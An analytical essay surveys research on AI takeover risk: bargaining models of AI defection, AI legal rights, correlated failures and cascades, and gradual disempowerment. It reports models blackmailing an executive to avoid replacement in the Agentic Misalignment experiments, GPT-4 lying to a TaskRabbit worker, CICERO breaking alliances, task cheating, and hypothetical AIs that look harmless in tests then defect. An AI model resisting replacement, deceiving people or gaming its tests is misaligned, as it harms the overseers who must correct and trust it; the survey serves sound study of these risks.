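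In the model, delegating more to the AI also weakens people's bargaining position, even if the AI gets no better at fighting. Suppose the AI runs so many services that a war would reduce people's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The AI's chance of winning is still 0.3, but war is now worth only 0.3 to people, so they would concede up to 0.7 to avoid it.

Treating "AI" and "humanity" as two parties is a large simplification. A company that switches off a trading agent isn't starting a war, and no government could speak for every owner of an AI. No one can bargain with a system that is simply malfunctioning, either. The model applies best to an AI that controls something important, has lasting goals and can make demands. Such systems account for a small part of what people delegate to AI today.

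### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make cooperation worth more to AIs by giving them some legal rights. Under current law an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law supports the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to move first. They model the situation with these payoffs, people's first and the AI's second:

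| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the delivery companies, so both attack. Threatening to punish the AI hardly helps, because it already expects to lose everything. Giving it a right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, because the AI would expect people to withdraw a right that burdens them and gives them nothing in return.

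Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines might start to deter it. These rights raise N in the threshold.

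The sum leaves out discounting, the preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 1% less to the AI than the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 300, however long they continue. For the total to reach 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. An AI that traded every few seconds might easily meet that condition, but one that expected its developer to replace it within months might not. The payoffs are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever an attack brings a large gain at once.

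Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear. An AI that expects people to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions. They cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That result may not carry over to AIs, because an AI, unlike those investors, might expect to become several times more capable within a year.

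The most serious objection is that an AI could use its rights to become stronger. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computing power with the proceeds, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also argue that people could remain useful trading partners even if AIs were better at everything, because an AI busy with its most valuable work would gain by leaving other work to people. This argument fails if the AI's scarcest resource is something people need to survive, such as energy.

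The last defence offered for AI rights is that a moderately powerful, misaligned AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. This holds only if conflict is the default. If people could have kept control of the AI by limiting its permissions, granting it rights would give up some of that control for little benefit. Rights would also make delegation harder to revoke, because an owner could not simply switch off an AI that can sue over its own destruction. Granting rights makes most sense once people can no longer control an AI, but by then it may be too late, and granting them earlier would be risky.

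### How current models have behaved

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiments on AI systems turning against their principals, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. No model tried blackmail when there was neither a planned replacement nor a conflict over goals.

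This is roughly what the threshold predicts for an AI that is about to lose its position anyway. But the scenario was highly artificial. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and the emails made the affair obvious. The researchers knew of no similar case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This difference could mean that tests understate the danger, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself stated.

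Older systems had already deceived people to do what they were built or told to do. Salib and Goldstein describe a safety test in which GPT-4 had to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. CICERO, Meta's system for the strategy game Diplomacy, played better than the average person, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it then broke.

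AI systems have also cheated by following the letter of an instruction without doing what its author wanted. Goldstein cites a Google DeepMind list with almost 100 examples. The list doesn't show how often AI systems cheat, because it leaves out the tasks they did properly. Even a low rate could matter in heavy use. If a company gave an agent 10,000 tasks a day and the agent cheated on 1% of them, that would be about 100 cases a day.

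### Persistence at a task and power-seeking

An agent is over-persistent if it breaks a rule to finish its task. It seeks power if it tries to gain or keep control because control will be useful for its goals more generally. Either motive can lead to the same action. Suppose a coding agent uses a colleague's password to reach a database. It was over-persistent if it needed the data for its task and would have asked for access if that had been quicker. Keeping the password for later use once the task is done is better evidence of power-seeking.

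GPT-4's lie to the worker looks like over-persistence rather than power-seeking, because it served only the task that the testers had set. Cheating on a task is also very different from power-seeking, because the agent usually just gets credit for work it hasn't done. The blackmail experiments come closest to power-seeking, since the models were trying to keep their positions. But Lynch and colleagues had given the models a goal in their instructions, and a model might have resorted to blackmail because it couldn't keep pursuing that goal otherwise.

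An AI that is too persistent in its task can be dangerous even if it doesn't want power and never considers whether it could defeat humanity. Suppose a grid operator tells such an AI to keep every district supplied. On a cold evening, protective equipment starts to disconnect several overloaded transformers. The AI finds a way to keep them running, and they burn out across the region.

The remedies also differ. Offering this AI property rights or a better bargain wouldn't help, because it isn't weighing cooperation against revolt. The remedy is to give it narrower permissions and install protective equipment that it can't override. Those measures would also restrain a power-seeking AI, which is a good reason to begin with them while nobody can reliably tell the two apart.

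### The sceptical case

Mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems are meant to show that AIs with many different goals would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that they establish much less than the case for existential risk needs. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone that it will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

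Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about an agent that can move between states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other choices lead to several further states. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states put the best outcome somewhere other than shutdown, because there are more of those other states. So for most reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown.

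Thorstad replies that developers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, and most ways of ranking those options don't put helping first, but we can't predict what a decent person would do by counting rankings. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to enter. So either the argument is a poor guide to real agents, or people could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

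An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows that an agent will strip resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this true but unsurprising, and compares it to the way he grinds coffee beans without concern for their welfare. The theorem doesn't show that an AI would care as little about people. If the AI gave high weight to the region where people live, it would move resources there.

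A sceptic can make a similar objection to the experiments. If researchers give a model its goal, tell it that it will be replaced and remove most of its alternatives, they learn how it behaves in that situation, but little about whether it has any lasting aim of gaining power.

Much of this criticism is right, and Carlsmith largely accepts it. He cites earlier work by Thorstad among the objections to such arguments, and admits that his own 2021 report paid too little attention to the costs and benefits an AI would face. But Thorstad concludes only that the theorems don't prove catastrophic power-seeking will happen, which doesn't rule it out. Whether developers can reliably give an AI the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks is an empirical question, and Carlsmith considers it open.

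The argument that partial delegation is dangerous also requires a much weaker premise than the one Thorstad attacks. An AI in charge of a dangerous function could cause a catastrophe without wanting to disempower humanity permanently. It could do so by resisting shutdown for a few hours at the wrong moment, or by trying and failing to secure its own position. Banks lock their vaults even though most people don't rob banks, and precautions against such an AI likewise don't require proof that AIs in general would behave this way.

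## How failures spread when many functions run on AI

An AI that runs a power grid can black out a region by burning out the grid's transformers. That alone would kill far fewer than ten million people, as would the failure of an AI that schedules a port or orders drugs for a chain of hospitals. A careful regulator might accept handing each of these jobs to an AI. But if the systems failed together, the result could be a catastrophe, because the region would have no port to bring in new transformers and no working hospitals while it waited for them. Systems can fail together because their failures share a cause or because one failure triggers the next.

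### The effect of a common cause

Suppose ten AI systems run ten regional grids, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that makes all ten fail at once, such as a faulty update from the company that supplies the model. That cause strikes in 0.1% of years, so the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1% in any year and about 3% over 30 years.

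Testing the systems one at a time wouldn't reveal whether they share a common cause of failure. In both cases, each system fails in 1% of years and the average number of failures a year is 0.1. Extra backups don't help much if the systems share a common cause. With only two systems, the chance that both fail is 0.01% if they are independent and about 0.11% if they share the cause. Adding eight more systems that share it lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 0.10%.

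The estimate depends on the "tenth", which is an assumption. Nuclear engineers estimate the equivalent figure for pumps and valves from decades of failure records. AI systems in critical roles don't have such records yet, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from tests of language models.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so not all of this agreement points to a shared flaw. But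 the finding about accuracy is worrying because it suggests that better models could make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

A similar pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If three forecasters' errors correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% at a correlation of 0.2. Some correlation is expected even among good forecasters, since they will all be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figure also comes from different questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a company that consults three AIs may learn little more than it would from one.

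Evidence from software bears more directly on whether backups fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated this with 48 versions written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found that failures overlapped substantially. This matters most when AI also checks the work. If one copy of a model writes a power grid's control software, a second reviews it and a third tries to break it, all three may miss a flaw that the model tends to overlook.

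Using different models also has a drawback. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning a single shared algorithm merely by analogy with a field planted with one crop. They find that a mix of algorithms is better at gathering information, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of those in the mix. They study decisions about people, where critics fear that one algorithm would reject the same applicants everywhere.

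Whether critical systems should share one AI model or use several depends on which failures people most want to avoid. Suppose a country has ten regional power grids. If all ten run on the best model, it fails in 0.5% of years and takes down every grid. If each runs on a different, slightly worse model, each model fails independently in 1% of years. The shared model causes half as many regional blackouts, an average of 0.05 a year instead of 0.1. But it also causes a national blackout once every 200 years on average, while the ten different models would practically never cause one. Each operator has good reason to buy the best model, and no operator is responsible for preventing a national blackout.

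Operators who choose different models may still share a supplier further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions increasingly depend on a small number of cloud and model providers. The European Union's DORA regulation addresses part of this problem by treating outside technology suppliers to financial firms as critical infrastructure. Such rules can make a shared supplier more reliable, but its failure could still disrupt many firms at once.

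### When one failure sets off another

Systems with nothing in common can also fail together if they react to one another. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The average total, including the first failure, is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until no systems are left to fail or somebody intervenes.

Whether people can respond in time depends on how fast the failure spreads. If each failure causes two more (R = 2), ten rounds bring down about 2,000 systems. People have more than a week to respond if each round takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second. Reactions are more automated in financial markets than in most industries, and official reports describe two market failures in detail.

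On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying.

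Share indexes that were already down about 4% lost another 5 to 6% within minutes. Many automated traders withdrew when they detected unusual prices, and without them some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and most prices had recovered within about 20 minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

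In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader in London, with "spoofing" the same futures market, which means placing orders to mislead other traders about supply and demand. They alleged that this had contributed to the crash, according to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association. So a manipulator and a badly designed sales program may have independently pushed the market in the same direction.

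Knight Capital's failure in 2012 began inside one firm, which let a program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, and on the missed server that switch still activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

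In 45 minutes SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, somewhat more than the figure Sotala gives, or about $10 million a minute. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. No automatic limit stopped the trading. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. By the time Knight stopped SMARS from sending orders, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and its loss came from these positions.

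Neither case involved modern AI or came close to killing anyone, though Knight's shows that people under time pressure can make things worse.

Researchers have recently studied whether AI agents would make such cascades more likely. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), about American banks, proposes that when two banks both use AI, their decisions become more alike in proportion to how far they share suppliers. A corrupted data source could then mislead every bank that relies on it at once, even if those banks had never lent each other money. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) considers shared errors together with feedback. Most studies of shared errors only ask each model a question, but in a market each agent's trade changes the price that the others see next, so shared errors can build on one another. Both papers rely on models and experiments rather than records of a real crisis,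 so they can't show how often one would occur, but they give a reason to doubt that testing each agent separately is enough.

### Christiano's cascade of automation failures

A society that runs on AI can't shut down overnight the way a market can. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a cascade might spread through such a society. In his scenario, AI systems run companies, police forces and armies, and some occasionally fail badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a police system might seize resources to prevent its own removal. People know there is a risk but can't tell how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

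Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The catastrophe probably begins with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems behave badly because the situation is unlike anything in their training. Their failures make the situation even less familiar, so more systems fail, and frightened people make further mistakes.

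Christiano assumes that many of the AIs seek influence, though the failures described so far could also be an accident among systems with no aims of their own. Training rewards good performance, and an AI that wants influence will perform well to gain people's trust. Tests meant to reject such systems may only teach them to look harmless. Once recovery becomes impossible, these AIs do better by securing influence after the disaster than by continuing to cooperate. For Christiano, the main difference from an ordinary accident is that the survivors would face capable AIs that they probably couldn't get rid of.

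The shock could thus act as a common cause of defection. A war or blackout that leaves people less able to respond raises every misaligned AI's chance of success at once, so many could cross their defection thresholds without any agreement among them. A commenter on the post objected that the AIs with the most influence would also have the most to lose, and would therefore try to prevent a catastrophe. The commenter added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Another commenter replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power for themselves during the same breakdown.

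Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking AIs by default, though he doesn't claim to know how often it would. His story describes what could happen if people fail to solve alignment, but in the comments he says he thinks they will more likely than not solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post is vague about which systems would have to fail. People would survive a cascade through shops and advertising, but they might not survive one through power, water and food distribution. Without influence-seeking AIs, the cascade could still kill a great many people, but the survivors would have a much better chance of rebuilding.

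### Bales's polycrisis

Harms other than system failures can also combine. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers harms including cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several such harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

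Bales assumes that no actor dominates the world. In his model, many governments, companies and other human institutions hold power, and none could ignore the united opposition of the rest. He also assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change and that no AI seeks unlimited resources, so he doesn't need the influence-seeking AIs that appear in Christiano's model. These assumptions apply only at the start, and the crisis could end with one group in control.

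These failures interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people may be able to buy protection from the harms, which would give them less reason to use their power to reduce those harms. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust institutions. At the peak of Covid, for example, Britain's health service had little capacity left for anything else.

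Emergencies can do more damage when they come together than when they come separately, because they exhaust the capacity to respond. Suppose a government can handle three emergencies at a time, and each one costs $1 billion if handled and $10 billion if not. Five emergencies in five different years cost $5 billion in total. If all five come in the same month, the government handles three and neglects two, and the total rises to $23 billion.

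From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting and extreme power, people could gradually lose control to AI systems as a whole, or AIs could take over a society too weak to stop them. An AI would need less ability to take over such a weak society, so trying would also be less risky for it.

The first two claims are easier to accept than the third. The WannaCry attack cost Britain's health service £92 million, and even a hundred such attacks in a year would not threaten humanity's future. Bales calls the three routes speculative and argues only that they are plausible enough to deserve study. He also deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI and concentrates on interactions that make things worse, although some could make things better, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter regulation. The model is most useful as a warning against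 assessing each harm in isolation, because a government may have to deal with several at once.

### Whether the old barriers would hold

The obvious objection to all these scenarios is that people have contained such cascades before. The flash crash was over within the hour, and people also recovered from two larger cascades in 2025. On 28 April that year, high voltage caused power plants in Spain to disconnect automatically, which pushed the voltage up further, and within about half a minute Spain and Portugal had lost nearly all their electricity. Operators restarted hydroelectric plants, brought in power from France and Morocco, and restored most of the supply by the next morning. In October a fault in Amazon's automation erased the internet address of a database service that many of its other cloud services relied on. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers repaired it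 by hand, though some disruption lasted most of the day.

This record is good evidence that complex systems are less fragile than they appear in theory. How far it applies to a world run by AI depends on which barriers contained past failures and whether those barriers would still exist.

Automatic limits would keep working best. A five-second pause in trading works the same way whether people or AIs are trading, as long as the AIs can't override it. But a pause helps only where stopping is safe. The Spanish power plants also had automatic protection, which disconnected them to prevent damage and spread the failure. Exchanges could also still cancel bad trades, but burnt-out transformers and deaths can't be undone that way.

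Outside help depends on the helpers being different enough that the same failure doesn't disable them too. France could send power to Spain because the French grid was still running. If the same AI model had run both grids and a faulty update had disabled it, France might have had no power to send.

Human repair is the barrier most at risk, partly because operators who rarely do the work by hand lose the skill. But AI could also make repair much better. At Knight Capital, an AI monitor would have read all 97 emails, the first of which arrived an hour and a half before the market opened, and could have noticed that SMARS was sending out far more orders than it received. For ordinary failures like this one, handing recovery to AI might well prevent more harm than it causes.

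The danger is failures that the monitors share with the systems they watch. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how such failures limit monitoring. If each monitor misses 10% of failures, five independent monitors would all miss the same one only 0.001% of the time. But if the underlying model can't recognise 2% of failures, any number of monitors built on it will miss at least that 2%. The paper concludes that AI used for detection and response helps mainly with reversible harm. To prevent the worst failures, it recommends using AI in advance to find and remove unnecessary access, simplifying systems, setting hard limits, and building monitors on different models.

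In the ten-grid example, suppose a separate recovery team, human or AI, fails to restore power in time in 5% of national blackouts. The yearly chance of a national blackout without timely recovery is then 5% of 0.1%, or one in 20,000. If the recovery team is instead an AI running on the same model as the grids, and the faulty update disables it too, the chance is one in 1,000. That AI might still have an excellent record, because it would have repaired every regional blackout until then.

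## Losing influence without any failure or revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI malfunctions, is misused or turns on its principals. Most of the routes to catastrophe so far involve at least one of these. Here, companies, governments and individuals would hand one job after another to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, and each AI would do roughly what its user asked. Eventually institutions would no longer need people and would have little reason to serve them.

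The argument depends on why institutions serve people now. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: no economy, government or culture has ever been able to run without people. Even a dictator has to keep enough farmers, clerks and soldiers alive and willing to work.

### What institutions need people for

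Most of the US economy consists of people making things for one another and buying them with their wages. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and labour's share at about 60%. If AI does the work, most people no longer get their income from wages. They might still live well on investments or state payments while AI-run businesses decide more and more of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because data centre operators outbid them for land and energy, even if entertainment is almost free.

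People may start to withdraw from a profession before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to take over translation in ten years won't spend five years learning to translate, and no agency will want to train her. Customers then have fewer human translators to choose from, which gives them another reason to use AI.

A government that lives on taxes from wages has reason to educate its people and keep them healthy. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Governments also need people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force might not refuse, and it might detect a protest movement before a crowd formed. Elections could continue throughout, while ministers asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what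 the existing law meant.

Culture, which in the paper includes beliefs and customs as well as art, has always needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could write, select and spread ideas by themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, later models trained on the posts, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, but this piece of culture lasts partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

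### Why one institution may not rescue another

If wages collapse, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the government just as the government stops depending on them. A general strike today costs the government tax revenue, but a government funded by AI companies could respond to a protest by stopping the protesters' payments. Regulating AI-made media carries a similar risk, because it gives the state more power over what voters read.

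Companies can also use their money to weaken the rules that restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing legislation and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation. But voters and governments can also restrain companies, as when frightened voters elect a government that breaks up a monopoly. The paper shows that links between institutions don't automatically protect people, but not that the links will make things worse overall.

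### Earlier versions of the idea

The first part of Christiano's post, before the cascade of automation failures, describes a slower failure that he calls "going out with a whimper". AI gets better at whatever people can easily measure. It can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. If an AI has to reduce reported crime, discouraging reports may be easier than preventing crimes.

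At first people notice when a measure is flawed and choose a better one. As society grows more complicated, they need AI to do this, and they have to give that AI a measurable target as well. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them feel influential. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while.

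*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which software automates most of management and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and robotics find it quicker to deal with one another, until this "production web" can run without anyone outside it. People get very cheap goods, so competition regulators, who look for harm to consumers, find no case against the companies. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

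Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where changing the whole group's mind can be easier than making one person go elsewhere. Likewise, correcting a single AI or company would achieve little if competition stayed as intense.

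These accounts depend on different kinds of AI. Christiano's systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and Critch's companies have opaque goals that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if each AI followed its instructions. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. That figure is a personal judgement and is far more specific than their own argument supports.

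Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive hypothesis, in which an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an accumulative one. "Decisive" here refers to the suddenness of the catastrophe, not to a decisive strategic advantage. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. If she is right, work on those everyday harms also reduces existential risk, although researchers often treat the two as separate subjects. Her accumulative hypothesis is closer to Bales's polycrisis than to gradual disempowerment, which needs no collapse and could happen during an economic boom.

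### The argument in five premises

The case for permanent disempowerment without any power-seeking AI can be put like this:

1. Institutions serve people largely because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Votes, laws and ownership won't be enough to replace it.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce one another faster than people can correct them.
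5. People will have no realistic way to regain what they have lost.

Rentier states are the best evidence that a government's need for its people affects how it treats them. A government with oil money can pay off the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, although Norway still taxes wages heavily and so still needs its workers. Governments also pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and many have children who work, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a government would treat people if it needed nobody's labour.

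Replacing most workers may not remove the need for people. Suppose a port automates 950 of its 1,000 jobs. The other 50 workers can still close it by going on strike, and each has more bargaining power than before. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages similarly rise early in automation and collapse later, before automation is complete. If that is right, workers might feel most secure shortly before they lose their leverage. The paper gives good reasons to expect pressure towards full automation, such as the low cost of copying an AI, but that pressure doesn't guarantee that AI will replace nurses and soldiers as well as clerks.

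### Owners, voters and honest assistants

Even if nobody had a job, people would still own the AI companies and be able to vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critical forum post, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The post therefore predicts that power will concentrate among shareholders, executives and officials. Its guess is that humanity as a whole losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

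This objection seriously weakens the claim that everyone would lose influence. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, since they would be powerless either way.

Owners might also lose influence slowly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose AI-run firms with no human owners hold 5% of all wealth and reinvest everything, growing by 10% a year. Human wealth grows by only 7%, because people spend some of their income. The firms' share reaches about 17% after 50 years and 46% after 100, even though human wealth grows more than 800-fold over the century. But a yearly tax of about 3% on the firms' wealth would stop this shift, which can't start unless the law lets an AI own a business.

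Legal ownership could also give people less control, as formal authority does when the agent knows much more than the principal. A shareholder can dismiss a board, but if she relies on an AI to judge the board, find a replacement and explain the accounts, it isn't clear how much she decides herself.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if each had an honest AI assistant to warn them. They would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier.

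Whether this works depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the user wants, each company's AI will help it compete. The AI may also warn that the race is dangerous, but as in the delegation game, a company that knows this can still lose by stopping alone. If "aligned" means protecting humanity's long-term interests, aligned AI would solve the problem almost by definition, but no company has a strong reason to build it. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets its principals correct it, would be enough. But citizens could still lose control of a government that stays in charge of its AI.

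People may also not want to be warned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world of about 20 leading AI companies in which most customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Some people keep using honest assistants, but the others dismiss their warnings as an attack. The post calls this scenario more convincing than expected, though it depends on AI being somewhat misaligned.

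### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that feedback in both accounts only makes the danger worse, whereas new technology has often provoked people to organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. He expects similar conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who lose their jobs or autonomy to it. He also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all follow the same path, because their institutions are so different.

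His "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI development, possibly before such AI exists. Expectations can be self-fulfilling, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes it fail, but a warning about disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly as something that AI surveillance might suppress. But resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that a defeated revolt can strengthen the existing order. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and they would have had much less if AI could have written equally good ones. His examples therefore suggest that resistance works best before AI can do the protesters' work, so gradual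 disempowerment remains possible if people wait too long.

Differences between countries also help only if the cautious ones can withstand pressure from the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that limit AI to fall behind economically, so that the most powerful economies are those whose people have the least influence. But a country can be poorer than its neighbours for generations and still govern itself. The argument holds only if the gap becomes so large that cautious countries can no longer defend themselves or refuse their rivals' terms.

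The claim that people would lose influence permanently is the least well supported part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily produce disempowerment, and a slow decline gives people time to study the problem and respond. But the decline could also become irreversible without people noticing, especially if they were getting richer. Sahoo adds that in 2050 AI systems might still govern by the values of 2026, after people's views have changed and they have lost the capacity to debate and revise the rules. Developers currently replace their models far too often for this to be inevitable. It would happen only if someone stopped updating the values or people lost their say in the updates.

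### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude to script romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged.

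One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a system that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

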